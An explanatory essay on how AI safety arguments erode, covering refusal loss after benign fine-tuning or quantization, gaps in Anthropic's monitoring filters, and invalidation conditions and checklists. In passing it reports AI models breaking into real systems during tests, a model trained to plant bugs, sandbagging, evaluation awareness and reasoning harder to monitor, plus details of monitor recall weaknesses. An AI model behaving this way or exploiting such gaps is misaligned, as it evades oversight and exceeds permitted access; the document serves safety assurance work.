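An instruction can have unexpected effects even when it reaches the model as intended. The third change to Claude Code in 2026 limited the agent to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3 percent drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after its release, and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change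 to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Whether safety training survives fine-tuning

Developers train a model to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Other engineers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. They may assume that harmless examples leave the refusals intact.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that later work showed the effect depends on which examples are used. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, as judged by a second model. The rate starts close to zero for a well-trained model.

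*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes an experiment close to ordinary engineering practice. The researchers fine-tuned two small public models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. They used a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights (the numbers that make up a model) and leaves the original ones unchanged. Safety fell substantially in both models, though less than after training on harmful material. When the researchers modified the method to protect the parts of the model involved in refusing requests, the models kept much more of their safety training and still achieved competitive results in mathematics.

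The largest figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (April 2026), which covers three models that take spoken input, four harmless datasets and two safety tests. After fine-tuning on the harmless data, the rate of unsafe answers rose from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent. In this worst case, the researchers had selected harmless recordings that lay close to harmful ones in the model's internal representation. An engineer who fine-tunes on an arbitrary collection of recordings should expect a smaller effect, but would have to measure it to know how much smaller.

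The same researchers found that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful requests internally but had stopped refusing them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly suggests that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs a harmful request towards a refusal. If so, the damage may be fairly easy to repair, as long as someone checks for it.

An engineer who fine-tunes a model for mathematics will normally check its mathematics and see an improvement. Screening the training data for dangerous content will not reveal a loss of safety, because the data contains no such content. Only repeating the safety tests on the fine-tuned model would reveal it.

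AI companies also deliberately change what their models refuse, usually because a model refuses too much. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described correcting an imbalance in its training data that had made a model refuse legitimate requests about AI safety research. Nothing suggests that this correction did harm. But *Safety Offset Learning* investigates the conditions under which teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones, so a company that makes such a correction has reason to test the model on both kinds of request.

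### Whether safety training survives compression

Large models are expensive to run, and engineers have two common ways to shrink them. Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely. A 16-bit format can distinguish up to 65,536 values, while a 4-bit format has only 16. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter least, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers hope the smaller model will behave almost like the original, and average test scores often suggest that it does.

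Average accuracy can hide large changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization flipped between 5 and 13.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. For example, if 60 of a compressed model's 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 45 change from wrong to right, more than a tenth have flipped, but accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who looks only at the average would conclude that little had changed, a mistake that *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns against in its title.

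Answers that reflect safety training can flip too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) examined questions on which the original models had shown no social bias. After compression to 3 bits, the models gave biased answers to between 6 and 21 percent of those questions.

The results for refusals vary more. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after 4-bit quantization. The original model refused a dangerous request, but the compressed version answered it in full, with no special wording from the user. These individual answers show that the failure can happen, but not how often. In the same study, pruning 10 or 20 percent of the weights also severely weakened safety training, though the extent depended on how developers had trained the model.

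Other researchers found quantization less damaging. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, a March 2026 study of models that read both images and text, 4-bit quantization preserved refusals better than pruning did. With one popular pruning method, safety behaviour changed abruptly when somewhere between 30 and 50 percent of the weights had been removed. The study also separates real refusals from incoherent output, which matters because a model that produces gibberish would score well on a test that counts only harmful answers.

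*Silent Alarm* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that quantization usually reduces a model's safety but can also make it more likely to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes leaves its trustworthiness unharmed. The compression method also matters. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares three ways of pruning 30 percent of Llama-2-7B-chat. The refusal rate was 0.57 when the parts involved in safety were protected, 0.38 with an ordinary method, and 0.32 with random pruning.

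An engineer therefore cannot predict from the type of compression alone whether a particular model will still refuse harmful requests. Like the fine-tuning experiments, these experiments show that a model's refusals can weaken, but not how often this has happened in products. Many of them used small public models. A company that repeats its safety tests on the compressed model would find most of the damage, but if it tests only the full model, it is assuming that the compressed one it serves is just as safe.

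### New tools and unmeasured filters

People can also put an unchanged model to new uses. Anthropic's April 2026 update stated this premise unusually clearly, after an exercise to check its pre-release audit. Staff had deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although it had succeeded in three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring did detect it.

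Anthropic reasoned that any similar hidden flaw in its real model would do no harm as long as staff kept using the model as they did then. Such a flaw would matter if their use changed, for example "with the introduction of a new tool or scaffold" (a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and memory). Anthropic knew of no such flaw, so this is a risk to the safety argument rather than a confirmed failure of it.

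Staff can also change how they use a model because the model is good. Mythos Preview seemed so reliable that they often gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models. Its early versions then showed their most worrying behaviour during complex internal work, not in the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first used the model internally, it had not known how much risk the model posed.

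The monitors that watch these agents change too. In Anthropic's main system, a model first flags suspicious records of agents' work. A second stage removes common false alarms and selects the most concerning cases for researchers, who read about 50 a week. The system's recall is therefore the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of real cases that the second stage keeps. If those figures were 90 and 80 percent, researchers would see 72 percent of real cases. If a change to the filters cut the second figure to 60 percent, researchers would see 54 percent, but they might welcome the change because it also removed some false alarms.

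Anthropic wrote that it regularly updates the exact filters in the second stage without measuring the effect on recall. Its one simple test of that stage, for flags from one of its two monitors, mixed five records from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them came through. That suggests 80 percent recall, but with so few records the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic had no measurement of whether the updates improved or reduced recall.

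The second stage had already dropped some real problems. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on, probably because it is designed to prioritise more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic took more care when it changed a first-stage monitor to reason before giving a verdict, running both versions on the same tests. In a set of 69 cases where Mythos Preview had completed a hidden task, the share flagged rose from 70 to 93 percent. Of seven records of reckless or insecure behaviour, the new version flagged five, while the old one had flagged six. The new version was better overall, but a company that assumed an upgrade could only help would have missed this drop.

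Monitoring coverage has also changed. After Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the blog rud.is (2026) noted that monitoring still did not reach all of the company's agents. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

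### Filters that had never covered some users

The August report also disclosed a failure that lasted much longer than the others. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that could have revealed the gap.

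In its February 2026 risk report, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed the classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report also listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers. The contractors were exempt in practice, but outside firms had vetted them, often inadequately. Anthropic has since revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

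When Anthropic searched old conversations with one of its models, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

The classifiers had never covered the contractors, so this was not silent erosion. The case is still useful to compare with the failures that users noticed.

| Failure | Time until the company corrected it | What users could notice |
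|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | Hateful public posts |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About 3 days to the first correction | Excessive flattery |
| Claude Code's word limits | 4 days | Worse code |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | A forgetful agent |
| Sonnet 4's misrouted requests | 30 days | Intermittently poor answers |
| Missing filters for contractors | About 11 months | Nothing unusual in ordinary use |

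Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they include only failures that companies found and disclosed. But the order is what one would expect if users detect many of the failures. Users complain when a model is offensive or incompetent. Hardly anyone complains when a filter fails to block a request, and the people best placed to notice may benefit from the failure.

A failure in Anthropic's tests also took months to discover. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Another organisation's test environment had mistakenly been left with internet access, although the instructions told the models they had none. Anthropic's first search for such cases missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, it found a fourth incident, from January. It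 then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic search to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read.

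## Tracing a change to the premises it affects

In most of these cases the company found the problem after the change had gone live. Change impact analysis is meant to find such problems earlier, by having an engineer work out which parts of the safety argument a change affects before making it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, requires this analysis when engineers modify earlier work. Kelly and McDermid complain that standards give little guidance on how to do it, and they propose a method of their own.

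### The five steps

Kelly and McDermid wrote their procedure for arguments drawn in Goal Structuring Notation:

1. Recognise that something has happened that could challenge the argument.
2. Find the element of the diagram that it challenges, such as a test report or an assumption.
3. Follow the lines from that element to the claims it might affect.
4. Decide how to repair the damage.
5. Repair the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

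One example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety argument includes the claim that the computer responds within five seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the program that performed the analysis.

The flaw casts doubt on the analysis report, the 2.7-second claim that rests on it, and potentially the five-second claim above that. But the tests still support the five-second claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected program. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning it is probably best. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineers rewrite the 2.7-second claim and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

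A repair is also a change, so the engineers have to check its effects. When they do this in the reactor example, they notice an assumption that the listed time for each computer instruction is correct. The new analysis will depend on that assumption as much as the old one did.

Damage to evidence spreads up to the claims that the evidence supports. Damage to context or an assumption also spreads down to everything beneath the claim it is attached to.

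### Why a method that misses nothing flags too much

The lines in the diagram show only what a change might affect. Kelly and McDermid call their approach "pessimistic" and leave it to a safety engineer to decide which flagged elements the change really affects. They suggest writing down the reason for each decision that an element is unaffected, because a wrong decision can leave the rest of the damage undetected.

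The engineer needs traceability links to follow a change from the system to the diagram. These links record which parts of the system each claim and piece of evidence depends on. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that follows the links and marks each element of the argument for revision, rechecking or reuse. Its example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not open or close above 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a redundant switch independently cuts the power to the door's motor. When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight elements for revision and four for rechecking.

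The algorithm misses no affected element, but only because it flags everything linked to something that changed. If a claim mentions both the speed sensor's control unit and the switch, removing the switch flags the whole claim. When Kokaly and colleagues linked individual terms instead of whole claims, the estimated effort fell from 48 units to 28. They assumed that a revision takes twice as much effort as a recheck, and did not time any engineers.

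The algorithm can safely flag fewer elements only if it takes into account what a change means. Suppose the designers add "stuck" to the door's two possible states, open and closed. A claim about what happens when the door is "not closed" now covers a new situation, so someone has to review it, while a claim about what happens when the door is open can stay as it is.

The guarantee also covers only the links people have recorded. In the coding-agent example, if nobody has linked the network's routing file to the premise about monitor coverage, the algorithm will report that a change to the file affects nothing.

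### How far a value can move before a claim fails

Many changes make a number somewhat worse, and the engineer needs to know whether the claim still holds. Sensitivity analysis calculates how far each number can move before the claim fails. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat apply it to a hypothetical aircraft's braking computer in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*. They start from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make the whole system fail, with a probability for each.

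The safety requirement is that computer faults cause a loss of braking commands on fewer than 33 flights per million. The estimated rate is 1.5 per million. A component called the validity monitor can cause the loss by itself, so its failure probability can rise only about 40-fold before the computer no longer meets the requirement. The electronics in one of the computer's two channels could become nearly 1,000 times less reliable before that happened, because the other channel can do the job alone and would usually still work.

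Jaradat and colleagues record each result in a safety contract, which guarantees a claim as long as certain assumptions hold. The contract for the validity monitor guarantees the limit of 33 per million if the monitor's failure probability stays below about 32 per million, no other component becomes less reliable, the monitor's failures remain independent of those of other components, and the logic of the fault tree stays the same. An engineer who wants to replace the monitor can check the new part against the contract without reworking the whole argument.

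In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) then suppose that managers want to fit a less reliable power supply in both channels.

| Failure probability of each power supply, per million | Loss of braking commands, per million flights | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5 (current model) | 1.5 | Yes |
| 300 | Under 2 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 28 | Yes |
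| 6,000 | 39 | No |

The last column changes abruptly because the two channels have to fail together. Each channel fails if its power supply or its electronics fail, and the electronics fail 150 times per million. With the 5,000-per-million power supply, a channel's failure probability is 0.00515. The probability that both fail is the square of that, about 26.5 per million, and other faults add roughly 1.5. By the same calculation, the claim no longer holds once each power supply's failure probability reaches about 5,450 per million, or 80 times the current figure.

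The original analysis, which changed one component at a time, allowed a single power supply to become more than 2,000 times less reliable. An engineer who relied on that figure to approve both replacements would have overestimated the allowable change by a factor of more than 25. Jaradat and Bate's later version therefore shares the margin among several components and recalculates what remains after each change. The two teams at the AI company had the same problem, because each used up a margin without knowing about the other.

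The AI company could write a contract for its monitor. Suppose the safety claim requires the monitor to catch at least 80 percent of misconduct. If the monitor's recall is 90 percent on the traffic it reads, it has to read at least 89 percent of all traffic. If recall drops to 85 percent, it has to read at least 94 percent. The network change in March cut coverage to 70 percent, which would have broken the contract at either level of recall.

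Few premises about AI systems can be quantified this way. In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate acknowledge that their techniques are less useful for software, because its failure probabilities are hard to quantify. It would be even harder to calculate how much a chain of thought can be exposed to reward before it stops being good evidence.

### What the analysis costs and how accurate it is

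Researchers often quote a figure of 50 to 100 hours per engineer per year spent on change impact analysis. It comes from *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016), which reports interviews in Sweden and India with 14 people at one company that makes industrial control systems. The figure assumes one analysis a week, taking one to two hours. This may be too low, since seven of the interviewees put the average at four hours or more. But they also found it hard to separate the analysis from understanding and fixing the problem, which they would have had to do anyway.

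If the number of analyses rose eightfold from one a week, as the typical Anthropic engineer's output of code has, they would take 400 to 800 hours a year, or roughly a quarter to a half of an engineer's working time. A company could reduce this by analysing several changes together, as the control-systems company did early in a project, or by giving part of the work to an AI model.

Before changing the code, developers at that company had to fill in a form with questions such as which documents to modify and which tests to rerun. The interviewees' most common general complaint was about motivation. One had seen newcomers "just filling in things for the sake of moving the issue through the process". Another said he could not tell whether his own answers were true. The engineers found it easier to work out how a change affected other code than how it affected requirements, specifications and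 tests. Most premises of a safety argument are also recorded outside the code.

A broader survey by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, received 97 valid responses from 16 application fields. Respondents complained most often about inadequate tools, but experience and automation did not seem to help much in avoiding difficulties.

The research tools have gaps as well. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. Most of the approaches produce false alarms. Fifteen find only the elements that a change affects directly, without tracing the effects through the rest of the argument. Only two estimate the size of the effect. None properly handles a change to an assumption about the system's surroundings, so an engineer has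 to check everything that depends on that assumption by hand. This is the most serious gap for silent erosion, because premises about how people use a system or what it connects to can easily become false without any change to the system itself.

Researchers have since tried other methods. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) mentions some that use machine learning or language processing to find the affected parts of an argument, and one that still relies on people to remove false alarms. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers mark in advance the elements where a later analysis should start, and estimate the cost of renewing the evidence for each. The review by Cârlan and colleagues compared what the approaches were designed to do, but did not measure how many affected premises engineers miss when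 using them, which a company would most need to know before relying on one.

### A new tool for the coding agent

Suppose engineers at the AI company want to give the coding agent a tool that releases code directly to customers. An engineer checks the safety case and finds the list of permitted tools, recorded as context for the main claim. Everything beneath the main claim inherits this context, so the new tool could affect the whole argument, and she goes through it piece by piece.

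- **Same model:** the weights have not changed, so this premise still holds. She records the reason.
- **Reward code:** this premise holds too, unless the company trains the agent to use the tool. New training tasks could expose the chain of thought to a grading model.
- **Monitor coverage:** she has to find out whether the monitor reads the commands that the agent sends through the new tool.
- **Monitor recall:** none of the 200 planted examples involved releasing code, so the company does not know how well the monitor detects misconduct of this kind.
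- **Sabotage tests:** the agent could not release code in any of them, so the results no longer cover everything it can do.

The argument also relied on an unwritten premise, that colleagues would review the agent's edits before customers received them. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can find how a new component affects existing claims, but cannot determine what new claims the component requires. The engineer has to realise for herself that the company now needs a claim about stopping or reversing a bad release in time.

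Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing the argument by weakening the claim, restricting the conditions under which it applies, or finding more evidence. The company could restrict the tool by requiring a person to approve each release. The argument would then depend on approvers reading the code properly, which may become less likely as they get used to approving good releases.

The company could also test the monitor by planting 40 new examples in which the agent misuses the tool. If the monitor flagged only 24, its recall on them would be 60 percent. Recall across the old and new examples combined would still be 85 percent (204 out of 240), which would hide a weakness where the agent can now do the most damage, so the company should report the new figure separately.

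*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists tool changes among those that need an impact analysis. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the system when a change gives it more physical authority. By the same reasoning, adding a tool that releases code deserves much more scrutiny than adding one that searches documentation, even though each adds a single line to the list of tools.

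### Changes to training

The engineer can trace the new tool's effects because she can describe what it does, but the effects of training are harder to trace. Suppose the company adds 5,000 office tasks to the agent's reinforcement learning to make it better at spreadsheets. This adjusts the model's weights, and everything the agent does depends on them. A complete set of traceability links would connect the weights to every test of the agent's behaviour, so the analysis would flag them all. That would be correct, but it would not help the company decide which tests to repeat first.

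*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives a reason for this difficulty. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, and cannot always trace its behaviour back to a design decision. The paper proposes a "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable outline of an argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The company would need to show that:

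- it followed a formal procedure for controlling and reversing updates;
- the new version does not perform significantly worse than the previous one on safety tests;
- regular measurements of the system's safety stay within limits that the company set in advance;
- records confirm that somebody revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

With this pattern the company compares the new version with the old one, so it does not have to predict everything that training might affect. But a weak test can miss a real worsening. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers to 5 of 500 test questions and the new version to 10. The rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the update would pass. For systems with no reliable standard of correct behaviour, the same paper recommends a stricter rule: the developer must show, with a stated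 level of confidence, that any worsening is smaller than a set limit. That rule would suit updates too.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the company accepts a loss of up to one percentage point at each update, the total loss could reach ten points after ten updates, even though each version was nearly as safe as the one before. The company should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed as well. A comparison covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, as OpenAI found when its update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The paper's case study, of a system for evaluating government tenders, uses a different pattern, so it provides no evidence of how well this one works.

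*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind's paper on its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not describe the system's parts, so an outsider cannot tell whether giving Gemini a new tool would change the system that the argument is about.

The reviewers also asked how long the argument would remain valid. They point out that Google DeepMind will be working to develop some of the abilities that Gemini lacks according to the argument, such as a good grasp of its own situation, because they make a product more useful. Yet the safety case includes no list of behaviours that would invalidate it, whereas Anthropic has published a table of such conditions.

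One of the reviewers' objections is to the premise that a model would need expert stealth to cause severe harm. They cite Knight Capital's trading losses and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm, without anyone having to hide anything. If the reviewers are right, engineers could weaken the safety argument by giving Gemini that kind of access, even if the model and its scores on the stealth tests stayed the same.

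Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months for a single round. They spent part of that time reconstructing information that Google DeepMind had not supplied, so reviewing a better-documented argument should take less time. Even so, reviewers could not repeat the process for every update.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers improve the documentation by describing the system, using an established method called STPA to analyse how it could cause harm, and building the safety case from that analysis. After a change, they could follow the links from the description to the parts of the case that need revision. This should work well for changes to tools, monitors and network routes, but after a change to training, developers would still have to retest the model.

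### Who starts the analysis

Tracing a change depends on someone suspecting that it matters. Kelly and McDermid admit that recognising a challenge to the argument "can be extremely difficult", and Jaradat and Bate point out that contracts don't solve this, because someone still has to work out which ones a change has broken. The engineer who added the release tool consulted the safety case, but the infrastructure team that moved the agent's traffic in March had no reason to.

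If a company requires an analysis of every change, as the control-systems company did for its source code, no one has to suspect a problem before a change is analyzed. But an engineer who does not know about a premise can still leave it out of the analysis.

Attaching the link to the code may be more reliable, because any edit to the routing file would then automatically alert the person responsible for monitor coverage. That would have caught the change in March if somebody had created the link. It would not have helped Cloudflare, where nobody had recorded that the feature file's size depended on the database's permissions.

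## Stating in advance what would invalidate a safety argument

An invalidation condition is an observable event, named in advance, after which people may no longer rely on a safety argument. A company can write these conditions by starting with the argument's premises and listing what would have to happen for each one to fail. Change impact analysis works in the other direction, from a change to the premises. An engineer can use an invalidation condition without understanding the whole argument, as long as she can recognise the event.

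For the coding agent, "monitoring becomes inadequate" would be a poor condition because people could argue for months about whether it had been met. A better one is "the monitor reads less than 89 percent of the agent's traffic," which uses the limit in the monitor's safety contract. The network change in March would have broken that limit immediately, but no one would have known without measuring coverage.

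### Anthropic's table of conditions

Anthropic included a table of such conditions in its October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote the report partly as practice, to find out early what might go wrong in preparing an argument that its policy could one day require. The table has 13 rows, each pairing a claim that the argument depends on with examples of events that could undermine it. Six of them, in simplified form, are:

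| Claim | Event that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model for dangerous goals | People start to use a newly fine-tuned model widely |
| Anthropic's tests can detect a talent for deception | With a new method, a model fails sabotage tests less than half as often as Opus 4 |
| The audit still works on newer models | A model's reasoning improves on Opus 4's by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
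| Many people can see what the model does | In a risky setting, fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Anthropic learns from credible information that one does |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times the reinforcement learning episodes of the previous one, or an equivalent jump in initial training |

The last row matters because Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4 came partly from earlier models, which people had used very widely without any sign of serious sabotage. That experience is weaker evidence about a model trained on a much larger scale. A developer can count training episodes, so there is little room to dispute whether this condition has been met.

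One row of the table, not shown here, covers a model whose skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then slowly declines for no clear reason. Anthropic would probably investigate whether the model was underperforming on purpose. An engineer who had never seen the table might take the decline as a sign that the model had become safer.

Anthropic says these events would "potentially undermine" a claim until somebody investigates further, so none of them would refute the argument automatically. After a new round of fine-tuning, it might repeat only part of the audit. If reasoning improved by much more than three months' worth, it would expect to revise the whole report and approve it again. Investigating first is sensible, since a false alarm should not force a company to abandon a sound argument, but it leaves the decision with the people who made the argument.

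Some conditions also require someone to judge what happened. One is met if a model that has passed an audit attempts an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise one of the risks in the report. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into real systems even though their instructions ruled out internet access. Someone would have to decide whether that was egregious misalignment or a mistake about where the models were.

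### Applying the table to newer models

By the time Anthropic finished the pilot report, it had released three newer models, and it used the table to decide which of them the argument covered.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 was covered. It had run a lighter audit on the model before release, including the SHADE-Arena test of secret sabotage, and found no greater cause for concern than with Opus 4. It judged the overall improvement "moderate" but withheld some details of the comparison. METR, which saw information that Anthropic had removed from the public version, agreed that Opus 4.1 was covered.

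For six of the 13 rows, Anthropic answered only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. That is probably true, but some of those rows concern events that have little to do with a release. For example, a government could come to rely heavily on Claude in a month when Anthropic releases nothing. Somebody has to watch for such events between releases, and the table does not name anyone.

Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models showed more evaluation awareness, meaning they were better at recognising when they were being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a clean audit is weaker evidence about its goals.

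No row in the table mentions evaluation awareness. The closest one covers a new assessment that casts doubt on whether the audit could withstand deliberate deception. Anthropic noticed the warning signs late in METR's review, so people studying the models found the problem without a specific condition to prompt them. The table still gave Anthropic a reason to acknowledge publicly that its argument did not extend to two models it had already released.

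### What happened to the table in 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, kept the table but replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.6 as the model for comparison. It also made some conditions broader and others narrower. One condition had been that a model could insert an effective back door into the company's software. The new report also required the back door to remain undetected in the production code, but the discovery of further weaknesses in Anthropic's security would also count.

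The row about other AI developers disappeared. In the same report, Anthropic expected major technology companies, including some other developers of advanced AI, to make substantial use of Opus 4.6, which would have called the 2025 argument into question. It still analysed the danger of sabotage at those companies and pointed out that its terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing models.

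A new row set a limit of 60 percent on the success rate in SHADE-Arena. A higher rate would "clearly be reason for concern". This limit was too loose to catch a change that Anthropic later considered important. Claude Mythos Preview reached only about 3.8 percent, and Anthropic came to regard even that as evidence that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Anthropic repeated the table in its first company-wide risk report, also in February, and applied the row about newly fine-tuned models. It had made two lightly fine-tuned variants without publishing audits of them. One refuses fewer requests and is mainly for safety testing, and the other is for classified government work. Anthropic now gave both a short automated audit. The first variant scored modestly higher on measures of deception and self-preservation, though still within the range of recent models. It was also significantly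 more willing to cooperate when told in its instructions that it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Anthropic saw little sign of severe or covert problems, but an engineer who assumed that light fine-tuning had changed nothing relevant would have missed these differences.

The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview has no such table. Anthropic wrote that many findings could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, and that it was "likely to redo" its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result. This doesn't tell an engineer which runs would require a new analysis. When Anthropic dropped the table, one of the claims in it had just become harder to support because Mythos Preview was a larger advance on its predecessor than earlier releases had been. Anthropic acknowledged this and gave less weight to its experience with older models.

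The August 2026 report covers misalignment risks only from models that already existed, according to thezvi. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can see how the rest of the argument would be affected if that claim were false, but they still need to know what event would show that it is false, and a hidden ability is one of the hardest things to observe.

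The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a fresh analysis between regular reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model used inside the company could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those it has analysed. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, rather than within 30 days of staff starting to use the model.

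These triggers respond mainly to more capable models. A network change that removed part of a monitor's coverage would meet neither. The policy also requires a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. But both this duty and the promise to report lapsed safeguards depend on somebody noticing the change.

### METR's assurance checklist

Anthropic chose the rows of its own table. METR reviewed the same pilot report from outside and drew up a list of what its own assessment would depend on. It sent Anthropic ten assumptions and asked the company to state whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

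- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability the review was concerned with;
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next, where nobody could read its reasoning;
- there was no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly honest or innocent, such as a penalty for writing about deception;
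- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose in tests, even in earlier versions;
- METR knew about any special tools or methods needed to bring out the model's full abilities.

METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Unlike Anthropic's table of future events, the checklist concerns the present, so it can reveal a premise that was false from the start.

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to make them available to employees, who might notice a mistake. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately.

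METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person is unlikely to have direct knowledge of everything on the list, from training to testing to access. METR's written follow-up questions were more productive, since they led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought.

Outsiders cannot examine the answers because METR could not publish them or reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had increased between models. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. The claim that progress was gradual rests partly on those estimates.

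The checklist's wording also lets a company that has never inspected its reward code truthfully answer that it knows of no reason to distrust the chain of thought. It would be better to ask what the company had inspected, when, and how. The answers go out of date, too. An engineer could expose the chain of thought to a grading model the week after the company responds, and the checklist has no step for telling METR.

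In a related criticism of the pilot report, METR wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. The table lists events that would matter, but it doesn't show whether a given event would raise the risk slightly or overturn the conclusion.

Invalidation conditions are also of little use if an argument was inadequate to begin with. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion, so the argument needed more work even if nothing changed.

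### Rules that require a fresh look

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the safety chapter prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office on each of its most advanced models. In the report, the developer has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

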